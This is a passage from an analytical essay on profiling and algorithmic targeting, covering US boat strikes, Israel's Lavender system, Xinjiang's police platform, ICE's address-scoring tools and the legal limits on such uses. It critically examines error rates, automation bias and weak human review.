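On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat that Trump said was operated by the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, and killed 11 people. By 24 August 2026, 67 such strikes in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific had killed 223 people, according to Toropin and Barrow (2026), in *U.S. strikes a vessel in the eastern Pacific, killing 2 people*. A strike on 30 November 2026 killed six more. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least 246 deaths in 73 disclosed strikes. The news agency UPI counts at least 249.

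In *'Enemy KIA'*, Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that Pentagon officials used the phrase "target signature" when briefing members of Congress in October 2025. The officials acknowledged that they did not know the names of the dead. The military rarely publishes its evidence, but it often says that a boat was on a known smuggling route. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, said that under this logic a vessel with certain characteristics is presumed to be carrying drugs. He also said that the government might have more direct information that it was keeping secret to protect its sources.

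After that briefing, Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee, said officials did not need to identify the people on board, only to show a connection to a designated terrorist organisation or an affiliate, according to The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing*. The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties* reports that she said the connection could be "as much as three hops away".

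Mara could be three hops from a fighter if her aunt had a neighbour whose son had joined the movement. If everyone had 50 contacts and no two people had the same ones, a single gang member would have 50 × 49 × 49, or about 120,000, people exactly three hops away. Real contacts overlap, so the number would be smaller, but it could easily include much of a fishing town. Jacobs did not say what counted as a hop or what other evidence officials wanted. The standard she described resembles consorting with known militants, which Heller judged inadequate, and a person three hops away need not have met a militant at all.

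The administration says it knows whom it is killing. In December 2025, the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said that its intelligence "absolutely confirms who these people are" and that every person hit was a "narcoterrorist". The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* quotes Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee, telling the Pentagon in reply to present the proof to Congress. Wilson's statement and the briefers' can both be true only if "who these people are" means what kind of people they are, which is how targets are chosen in a signature strike.

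Jacobs also said the officials admitted they could not hold or try the survivors of one attack, because the evidence would not meet the required standard. The two survivors went home to Ecuador and Colombia. Colombian authorities released their citizen for lack of evidence, according to President Gustavo Petro. A weak criminal case does not prove that he was innocent, since intelligence may be inadmissible in court and the strike had destroyed any cargo. But courts can usually discover such weaknesses only when someone survives. Toropin and Barrow report that 28 people initially survived the strikes and that rescuers saved only three.

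The administration argues that the law of war applies because the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. An armed conflict with a non-state group normally requires that the group be organised and armed, and that the fighting reach some intensity. When CNN examined the campaign in late 2025, American forces had reported no fire from the boats. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Intercept that the facts did not amount to an armed conflict and that the people on the boats were civilians entitled to due process. Congress had not authorised the campaign. Britain stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats because it believed the strikes were illegal.

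If Harrison is right, the stricter rules on law enforcement apply, so Heller's table does not help the administration. Coast guards may stop a boat, board it and arrest its crew, but they may not kill people for smuggling.

The administration's case is weak even if there is an armed conflict. Smuggling cocaine for profit is not designed to help one side in a war defeat the other, and any harm the drugs or proceeds cause is several steps removed. Under the ICRC's tests, the crew would be civilians unless they also had a combat role. The administration would need a much broader test, like the one some American lawyers applied to the Islamic State's oil drivers, and even then it would have to show that the people on a particular boat belonged to the enemy.

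In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether the military followed its own six-phase targeting procedure. The review will not consider whether the strikes were legal.

### Going to court

Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whose phone SKYNET ranked highly, was one of the few people with documentary evidence that a program had singled him out. In March 2017 he and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued the US government in federal court in Washington to have their names taken off the kill list. Kareem said he had narrowly escaped five air attacks in 2016 and believed he was the target.

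Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims in June 2018. To sue, a person must show an actual or threatened injury. The leaked slide suggested that the NSA thought Zaidan might be a terrorist, but she found that it did not show he was on the kill list, and that any connection between the two was speculation. Her reasoning follows the ordinary rules, but it makes suing almost impossible for someone a program has selected, because they must first prove what happened after they were selected, and only the government knows that.

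Collyer let Kareem's case continue and held that, as a US citizen, he had a constitutional right to challenge a decision to kill him. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security. In September 2019 Collyer dismissed his case as well, because the court could not decide it without the secret information.

Kareem appealed, and in January 2021 the appeals court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case on a narrower ground, lack of standing. It found that he had not plausibly alleged that the United States was responsible for the attacks or had aimed them at him, since many forces were fighting in Syria at the time. The court did not decide whether the government may put an American on a kill list without a hearing.

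## Does human approval catch the errors? The evidence from Gaza

Zaidan and Kareem never learned what American officials had done with the information about them. Supporters of the intelligence-aid view accept that a program will flag some of the wrong people, but they rely on officers to check the information and reject those names before anyone fires. The best-documented test of those checks is the use of Lavender, the Israeli army's system for rating people in Gaza. The army and the officers who say they used it disagree about how it worked and, above all, about how carefully people checked its output.

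### How Lavender reportedly works

Two senior Israeli officers described this kind of technology before the war, and Human Rights Watch has examined their disclosures. One of them led work on AI and data science at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. In a February 2023 talk, the officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool based on the same technology.

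The officer's method was positive-unlabelled learning. A spam filter learns from messages marked as spam and messages marked as genuine. An intelligence agency often has only positive examples, the people it is confident belong to an armed group, and knows little about everyone else. The program learns which records set the known members apart, then ranks the rest of the population by resemblance to them. Human Rights Watch calls the unlabelled people "negative", but nobody has established that they are not members. SKYNET's analysts had the same problem with their randomly chosen phones.

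If the known members are a random sample of all members, a simple relation holds:

Pr(already known | records) = c × Pr(member | records),

where c is the share of all members whom the agency already knows. The program can estimate the left-hand side, so it can rank people in the right order. To turn that estimate into a probability of membership, analysts must also know c. Suppose the estimate for Mara is 0.16. If the agency knows one member in five, the chance that she is a member is 0.16 / 0.2, or 80%. If it knows one in two, the chance is 32%.

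The known members are unlikely to be a random sample. One officer later told journalists that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Lavender was mainly used to find such people, who may have behaved quite differently from the members it learned from.

The other disclosure is a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 and wrote under a pen name. It describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. According to Human Rights Watch, the signs that Sariel thought could raise suspicion included sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. It is not publicly known whether Lavender used these signs. If it did, the war would have made changes of phone or address nearly useless as signs, because displaced families change both.

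### What the officers told journalists

Most of what the public knows about Lavender's use comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI tools for choosing targets. All six spoke anonymously.

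They said that Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers set the score above which someone became a potential target, and they changed it. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days with too few targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. At its peak, the list had 37,000 people, which is how many the program marked as suspects, not how many the army attacked.

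The list also depended on what the army meant by a Hamas operative. When the army used a broad definition, B. said, the program began to propose police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team had included employees of the Hamas-run interior ministry among its examples of operatives.

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For junior operatives, the sources said, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets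 in Gaza* quotes one officer, in English translation, as saying he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

A separate tool, called Where's Daddy?, signalled when a marked person entered the family home, which the air force could then bomb. Hours could pass between the signal and the strike. One officer recalled that the army had placed a man at home at eight in the evening. By the time the air force struck at three in the morning, he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were in the building. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm further technical details.

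The same sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. If the name was wrong, a strike could therefore kill a whole household without the military gain that was supposed to justify the risk.

Sophia Goodfriend wrote in the London Review of Books that her own sources had confirmed the wide use of Lavender, Where's Daddy? and the Gospel, a tool that proposes buildings as targets. The 20-second figure has weaker support because it is one officer's description of his own routine. In *NAZA*, a statement about their documentary of the same name, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe interviews with 24 soldiers over three years, but say that some of the testimony had already appeared in Abraham's articles. The film therefore adds witnesses but is not an independent check on the first six.

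### What an error rate of 10% means here

The reported 10% is the share of names on the list that were wrong, which means a precision of 90%. On a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been listed wrongly. That is roughly 0.16% of everyone in Gaza who did not belong to an armed group, close to the 0.18% false alarm rate in SKYNET's first test. SKYNET's precision at that rate was probably below 1% because couriers were so rare, whereas the Israeli army was looking for tens of thousands of people in a small territory.

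The staff checked the list at one threshold. Each time officers lowered that threshold, they added people whose records looked less like those of known members, which would normally reduce precision. Sampling error matters less. If the staff checked 300 names, the true precision would probably lie between about 87% and 93%.

The sample also measured agreement with the army's idea of membership. If the checkers counted an interior ministry employee as Hamas, his name was recorded as a correct identification, although under the ICRC's test he would be a civilian unless he also had a combat role. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had passed from an operative to a son, a brother or a stranger. It is unclear whether the checkers confirmed who was carrying each phone.

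### The army's account

The Israel Defense Forces reject most of this. In a statement first published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) says it is "completely false" that AI systems select targets autonomously or that the army uses them to strike in breach of international law.

The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references intelligence the army already holds about operatives in Gaza. It says that staff regularly update the database and verify its data, that it is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and that a person's presence in it cannot be the sole basis for treating him as a target. The Gospel, which the army calls by its Hebrew name, Habsora, suggests buildings and other objects that an analyst might examine. According to the IDF, neither tool orders strikes or produces intelligence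 that an analyst could not otherwise obtain.

A binding procedure of the Intelligence Directorate requires a trained human analyst to identify every target. The analyst must find that a person belongs to an organised armed group or is taking a direct part in hostilities. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after hearing from other specialists. For each strike, the commander must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The IDF argues that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

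The army repeated the main points in its reply to the film. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), it argued that the interviews mostly concern early intelligence gathering and reveal little about approval, in which legal advisers take part. The Guardian, which published the film, says that some interviewees had worked on several stages, including final approval, and that it compared their testimony with leaked classified documents.

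### Where the accounts conflict

The IDF's statement describes in detail what the rules require but gives no information about how officers applied them in October and November 2023. It does not mention scores or a threshold, and it gives no review times.

| Question | Officers who spoke to Abraham | IDF | Records that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A program that scores residents from 1 to 100 | A database that cross-references existing intelligence | The software, its training labels and the stored scores |
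| Could a listing be enough? | Yes for junior operatives, if the target was male | No, an analyst must assess the intelligence | Instructions from October 2023 and a sample of target files |
| How long did a review take? | About 20 seconds, in one officer's case | No figure | The times at which officers opened and approved each file |
| How often did people refuse? | Approval was close to automatic | No figure | Refusals at each stage, with reasons |
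| How did the army weigh civilian deaths? | A preset limit for all junior operatives | Separately for each strike | The estimate and approval for each strike |

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that both sides may be describing something real. The army describes how its tools and procedures should work, and the officers describe what happened under pressure after 7 October. This is plausible, and Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* reports that criticism of overreliance on AI has emerged inside the army too. But it doesn't fully reconcile the two accounts. If the procedure forbade officers to rely on a listing alone and they still did for weeks, either many of them broke a binding rule or someone senior told them to set it aside. The instructions from October 2023 would show which happened.

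Elliott also tried to estimate how much time reviewers had. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He assumed that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any moment, and thought it implausible that they could have reviewed targets carefully at that rate. By his figures, each lawyer would have had nearly 17 minutes per target, about 50 times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. This suggests haste but does not confirm the officers' account.

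A former US military lawyer named Cox replied below Elliott's article that not every target file needs a lawyer and that readers should treat unnamed sources with great caution. Cox recalled reviewing thousands of files and several times raising a concern that prevented a strike from killing civilians. This is one person's recollection, but it is some of the best support for the intelligence-aid view. Cox did this work during the later part of the Afghan war, at a far slower pace than in Gaza.

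### Do people overrule a machine?

Even an officer with enough time may miss a system's errors. In an experiment on automation bias by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people flew a simulated aircraft, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to report a problem, the people using it missed about 41% of the events, compared with 3% for people without it. Many also followed its wrong advice when working instruments contradicted it.

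*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with or without advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. People's reliance on the adviser also changed with the difficulty of the task and with how competent they were told the adviser was. Israeli officers who had heard that Lavender was 90% accurate had received a strong endorsement of its competence.

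*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a smaller experiment, relevant to rare targets, in which 46 people classified three diseases with an AI aid trained on either balanced or unbalanced data. Training the aid on unbalanced data made people worse at judging when to rely on it, and their own neglect of base rates aggravated the problem.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public, and found that the military group was better calibrated in its views of AI and less prone to automation bias. This contradicts Deeks's expectation that the bias would be at least as strong in soldiers as in judges. The paper presents its findings as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population, and suggests that training can reduce the risk.

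The same study points out that a flawed system can also cause harm because of senior commanders' decisions, whatever the individual operator thinks. If the officers' account is right, the army told them to treat Lavender's output as an order in Gaza. An officer could obey that instruction without placing undue trust in the machine, and in that case training in scepticism would not help.

B. did trust the system. He said he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine worked coldly. Grief and anger do distort judgement, and a program has neither. But people in the same state of mind decided how low to set the threshold and how many civilian deaths to accept, so their anger still affected the result.

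### How good would a reviewer have to be?

Take a list of 100 names of which 90 are right. If reviewers never reject a right name, they must remove about nine of the ten wrong ones to bring precision up to 99%. In general, if a share q of the names is right before review, the share of errors that reviewers must catch to reach precision P is

k = 1 − q (1 − P) / (P (1 − q)).

| Precision before review | Errors to catch for 95% | Errors to catch for 99% |
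|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 7% | 99.6% | 99.92% |

The last row is the list of supposed fighters from Mara's province. Human reviewers could not plausibly meet that standard, so a commander who wanted a reliable list would have to start with better evidence.

Checking only a target's sex catches few errors. If two of the ten wrong names belong to women, removing them raises precision from 90% to about 92%, but the brother or son who inherited a phone stays on the list.

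According to the opinion article *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), the army said that it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. The figure includes buildings and military sites, so it shows only the pace of the campaign. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 430 proposals in less than two and a half hours. At 30 minutes each, the work would take 215 hours and require 27 officers on eight-hour shifts. At two hours each, it would require about 108 officers on the same shifts.

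A large army could spare 100 officers, who could have reviewed the whole list of 37,000 in about three months at two hours a name. The main drawback would have been delay, which political leaders did not want. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked two days into the war why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and dismissed the reply that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

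Adding reviewers catches more errors only if they don't all miss the same ones. Suppose the analyst, the approving officer and the commander each catch half of the errors that reach them. If they judge independently, one error in eight gets through, and the precision of a list that began at 90% rises to 98.6%. If all three read the same summary and miss the same errors, half get through, and precision rises only to 94.7%. The IDF's three stages could produce either result.

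### What makes review real

A reviewer needs evidence that did not go into the score. The IDF says that Lavender links existing intelligence sources, so an analyst who returns to those sources may be rereading the program's input. An observed act, or a report from someone with no connection to the phone data, would be a better check.

The order in which an officer sees information also matters. Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar who discusses Lavender in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, warns of anchoring bias, in which a high confidence score shapes every later judgement. Officers could avoid some of this by recording their own assessment before they see the score. Andersin also argues that armies may need to slow their decisions and limit such systems where civilians are present. A minimum review time would help, although it would not ensure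 that officers read the information in front of them.

Reviewers must also be free to refuse without being penalised. B. described superiors shouting for more targets, and another officer said that whenever the army called off a strike, staff moved straight to the next name, with 36,000 waiting. Elliott reports that Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic who defends the army's procedures, says lawyers and commanders sometimes send proposals back. i24NEWS reports that, as of December 2026, the army had not disclosed how often officers overrode the tools. That figure would help show whether officers catch errors. An officer who handles 60 names a day from a list that is 10% wrong will see about six wrong names daily, and if he refuses none in a month, he has approved about 180 of them.

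In earlier wars in Gaza, Abraham reports, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. His sources said the army dropped this check for junior targets to save time. If so, the army had no way of noticing that the error rate had risen above 10%, and families had no official finding that a strike had killed the wrong man.

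An army could also test its reviewers directly, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. It could mix files on people it knows to be civilians into the queue, with a safeguard to stop those files from reaching a pilot, and count how many the officers approve. This would give a measured value for k, which neither the Israeli army nor its critics have produced.

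## Detention and deportation by profile

Using profiles to detain or deport people looks easier to defend than using them to kill, because an agency can release a prisoner or restore a visa. Detention and deportation can also reach far more people than targeted killing, because they don't require a war and governments already have the police stations, border desks and cells.

### Does a smaller harm justify weaker proof?

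The law already accepts weaker proof for milder measures. In the United States, an officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to arrest them. The government needs clear and convincing evidence to deport someone it has lawfully admitted, and a jury must find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt to convict.

A simple calculation seems to justify treating profiles the same way. Let p be the chance that a flagged person is a real threat, B the harm that detaining a real threat prevents, and C the harm that detention does to an innocent person. On average, detention prevents more harm than it causes if

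p > C / (B + C).

p must be above 50% if C equals B, above about 9% if C is a tenth of B, and above about 5% if C is a twentieth of B.

The list of supposed fighters in Mara's province had 53,750 names, of which 7% belonged to actual fighters. By this reasoning the army may not shoot everyone on the list, but may lock them all up if it keeps each detention short enough. It would then imprison 49,750 innocent people. If each spent a month in a cell, they would lose about 4,100 years of freedom in total. The formula also leaves out the effect on the province of detaining more than one adult in twenty.

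Courts avoid this result by requiring a certain kind of evidence as well as a certain amount. The European Court of Human Rights requires an arrest on suspicion to be based on facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person arrested may have committed an offence. Mara's file contains no such facts, and a higher score would not add any.

### Xinjiang's platform

The largest documented use of profiles for detention took place in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most of the country's nearly 11 million Uyghurs live. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), Uyghur rioters killed nearly 200 people in the regional capital in 2009, and attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities from 2013. The government responded with a campaign that,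 by credible estimates, put up to a million people in camps.

Police ran much of this campaign through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) was the first to describe in detail. The platform collected number plates, ID checks, phone identifiers and camera images, and combined them with bank, health and family planning records. Officials also visited people at home, in some cases every day, and added what they saw to the system.

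Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officers used and had a Berlin security company reverse-engineer it. *China's Algorithms of Repression* lists the behaviour that the app treated as suspicious. Officers had to investigate people who avoided their neighbours, seldom used their front door, used more electricity than normal, had stayed abroad "too long", or had a phone that had dropped off the network. The app classed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Officers could also investigate someone because a relative had taken out a new phone number. Some criteria concerned religion, such as giving money to a mosque, but most did not mention religion or ethnicity.

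For each alert, an officer carried out what the app labelled an investigative mission, visiting the person, asking questions and choosing an explanation from a menu. For high electricity use, the choices included new appliances, renovation, being a farmer, and "no explanation". The officer then recorded whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, the app could instruct officers to collect information from someone, hold them for interrogation or arrest them on the spot.

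Officials were supposed to act on the platform's lists the same day, and the app graded their performance. The campaign also detained officials it judged disloyal, especially those from ethnic minorities, so an officer who cleared too many people had reason to worry about his own safety.

ICIJ's experts describe the platform as artificial intelligence that predicts crime. Human Rights Watch examined the app and concluded that much of the platform worked by simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate". The researchers could not log in or see the central system, so it may have done more than the app showed. But a government that controls the police does not need accurate inferences to detain people on a vast scale, and research on how well models predict political views has little relevance to a case like this.

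Secret police bulletins that ICIJ obtained show what happened to people the platform flagged. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the figures for about a week in June 2017 in four areas of southern Xinjiang.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
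| Officials could not yet act | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |
| Total flagged | 24,412 | 100% |

Some of the 5,508 could not be found, and others had died while someone else went on using their ID cards. Officials detained 87% of the rest of the people on the list. They cleared at most about 2%, even counting everyone in the last group as cleared, so human review hardly changed the list. The Israeli army has never published the equivalent figure for Lavender.

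Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, in western Xinjiang. One woman was on the list because the platform had recorded four calls from a foreign number, and when researchers rang it they reached her sister.

China's embassy in London called the leaked bulletins "pure fabrication and fake news". It said there were no detention camps, the vocational centres existed to prevent terrorism, trainees could go home regularly, and Xinjiang had had no terrorist incidents in three years. A Foreign Ministry spokesman had earlier accused Human Rights Watch of prejudice and of distorting facts, though Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reports that he declined to discuss the group's specific claims. An expert in classified Chinese documents told ICIJ that the leaked papers matched every official template he had seen.

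Even if the claim about terrorism is true, it does not justify how people were selected. A government that locks up a large share of a population will probably catch some people who would have attacked someone, whatever criteria it uses. The police also credited the platform with catching a petty thief and a person involved in unlawful financial dealings, but those cases do little to justify sending 15,683 people to camps in one week.

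### Visa holders' posts

In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of support for Hamas. The next month, the immigration service announced that it would count antisemitic activity online against people applying for immigration benefits. It completed 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year.

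The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) sets out the government's position in a lawsuit by three labour unions. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order making it policy to protect citizens from foreigners who plan attacks, threaten national security or "espouse hateful ideology", and another calling for action against antisemitic harassment and violence. The government's lawyers also pointed to a State Department cable that allowed consular officers to revoke a visa only if they had "particularized information", not mere suspicion, that a specific legal ground applied.

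On paper, this rule requires individual suspicion and is much stricter than Xinjiang's. But "hateful ideology" describes an opinion, so even particularised information that a student holds such an ideology concerns only what the student thinks.

The case that went furthest shows how officials chose people. At a two-week trial in Boston in July 2025, a senior official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) testified that his analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that publishes profiles of campus critics of Israel, so someone outside government had done much of the profiling by hand.

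On 30 September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by pursuing a policy of detaining and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* records that in January 2026 he set the policy aside and ordered that courts should presume retaliation if the government worsened the immigration status of a member of the groups that had sued. According to the AAUP, the professors' association among those groups, the government could rebut this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, for instance of a later criminal conviction. The Institute also records that the appeals court suspended that part of the order. The government filed its latest brief on 29 October 2026, and in late November the court had still not set a date for argument.

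A federal judge in California, Noël Wise, reached a similar conclusion in August 2026 in a case that Stanford's student newspaper had joined, according to ABC News' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (2026). Wise struck down parts of the deportation provisions because they violated free speech and were too vague. But another judge threw out a challenge to the screening of accounts belonging to student visa applicants abroad, Inside Higher Ed reports.

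The unions' own case has centred on whether they may sue. The *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for them by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, alleges that the government uses AI to search noncitizens' posts for views it dislikes. The government replies that none of the unions' members faces an imminent threat, and that Congress requires people to raise such claims in their own deportation proceedings. That position leaves little room to challenge a screening system before it has selected someone, though the system may already affect people by then. In a survey of union members, EFF found people who had changed what they posted or stayed away from rallies, and one who had not reported unpaid wages for fear of drawing attention.

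### A map of addresses

ICE also buys software to find people. TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations* reported a contract worth almost $30 million in April 2025 with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, for work that included "targeting and enforcement prioritization". In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described ELITE, a related Palantir tool that can map possible deportation targets, compile a file on each, and give a confidence score for the person's current address. The data come from government databases, data brokers and the open internet.

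The score measures whether someone lives at an address, not whether ICE may deport them. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes testimony that 404 Media obtained from an Oregon court case, in which an ICE official said that agents using the score would go somewhere with many pins on the map rather than to a house with one pin and perhaps a 10% chance of finding the person there.

Choosing locations with many pins makes sense for ICE. If each pin has a 10% chance of leading agents to the person they want, nine in ten trips to a single pin will fail. If thirty such pins sit on one apartment block, and the chances are independent, agents have a 96% chance of finding at least one person they want and should expect to find three. But they will also meet the block's other residents, who face armed officers because they live near people the software has marked. According to Skinner, Palantir's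 manual warns users not to choose locations this way.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, describes ELITE as software that tidies up address data and is not a principal basis for any decision with legal effects. The department therefore does not class the tool as "high impact", which would require risk checks under federal policy. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, find this hard to reconcile with the testimony. They also point to a law that requires agencies to notify people before acting against them based on matched records, and to let them check the data. It is unclear whether the law covers ELITE, and they found no sign that ICE had notified anyone.

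Other safeguards look weak too. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, and that recruits could use the tool before they had passed background checks. *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) cites internal documents stating that Palantir was preparing to load voter data into one of ICE's tools, a use that people did not expect when they registered to vote.

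### Exposed by an app

A behavioural profile can lead to someone losing their job without any police involvement. In July 2021 the general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops resigned after The Pillar, a Catholic news site, told the conference what it planned to publish about him. The site had obtained commercial app records and matched one phone to him by the places it had been. It said the phone had regularly used Grindr, a dating app for gay men. Grindr said it did not believe it was the source of the data, and the former general secretary later sued the company. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that a group of Catholics in Colorado had spent millions of dollars on such records and passed its findings to bishops.

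In this case, the app's name disclosed the user's sexuality, so no model was needed to infer it from Likes. The only inference was whose phone it was. Elsewhere, such data can lead to prison. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that security forces in several countries of the Middle East and North Africa had entrapped gay people through dating apps and used chats and photographs from their phones to prosecute them.

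### Suspicion, equal treatment and a right to reasons

In a country with working courts, a person selected by a profile can usually object that nothing links them personally to an offence, that the selection was discriminatory, or that they cannot contest reasons nobody has given them.

Germany's Constitutional Court has gone furthest in requiring individual suspicion. In February 2023 it extended the reasoning of its "sleepers" ruling to police data analysis in Hesse, which used Palantir software, and in Hamburg. It struck down both states' provisions because they let police combine records about people, including many never suspected of anything, even when there was no sufficiently specific danger.

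A judge in Los Angeles barred immigration agents from stopping people solely because of their apparent ethnicity, their Spanish or accented English, their type of work or their location. In September 2025 the US Supreme Court suspended that order while the case continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that ethnicity alone could not justify a stop but could be a relevant factor alongside others. The factors listed in the order form an unwritten profile that officers apply, similar to the "men of military age" signature in drone strikes.

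The leading European judgment on reasons and appeal came in 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice considered a law under which police screen everyone who flies into or out of the Union. The court noted that at least five in six people flagged by the automated screening in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on individual review, to be false matches. It allowed screening to continue within limits but ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, reasoning that people cannot effectively challenge a result in court if nobody can say why a program picked them.

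### The European bans and their gaps

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned two relevant practices since February 2025. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how police handle personal data.

| Rule | What it forbids | What it allows or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: predicting crime | Using AI to assess a person's risk of committing an offence solely from profiling or personality traits | Software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime |
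| AI Act: biometric sorting | Using AI to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from a person's biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, including by police; inferences from other kinds of data |
| Law Enforcement Directive | Decisions that seriously affect people and rest solely on automated processing; profiling that discriminates on sensitive grounds | Automated decisions that a law authorises with safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention |

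An agency can avoid a rule against "solely" automated decisions by having an official sign them. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice limited this loophole under the EU's general data protection law, holding that a score itself counts as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it when deciding. If courts read the police rules the same way, an officer who approves nearly every name would not make the system lawful, and figures like those from Xinjiang would be evidence of heavy reliance on it.

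The crime-prediction ban covers offences by individuals. It does not generally cover forecasts about places, so a map of promising apartment blocks would probably fall outside it. A forecast that a traveller will overstay a visa would probably fall outside it too. The biometric ban would stop police from using a woman's photograph to guess whether she is a lesbian, but not from using her Likes. The Directive partly fills this gap by allowing police to process data about sexuality, politics or ethnicity only when strictly necessary.

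National security is the widest exception. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Directive does not cover activities outside EU law, which include national security. If Mara lived in the EU, a police force could not detain her on her score alone, but an intelligence service could compute the score and put her under surveillance without breaching either law. The European Convention on Human Rights would still bind the intelligence service. A government can invoke national security under the Convention too, but must show that the interference was lawful and necessary.

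The AI Act treats many other police and migration tools as high-risk, so their makers and users must test them, keep records and ensure human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year European lawmakers considered a European Commission proposal to postpone them to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not affect the two bans.

### What release restores

In March 2025, masked officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student in Massachusetts who had co-written an article in her university's newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. A judge freed her about six weeks later, a remedy that is not available to someone killed in a missile strike. But she had spent those weeks in a cell in Louisiana, and other foreign students had seen the video of her arrest.

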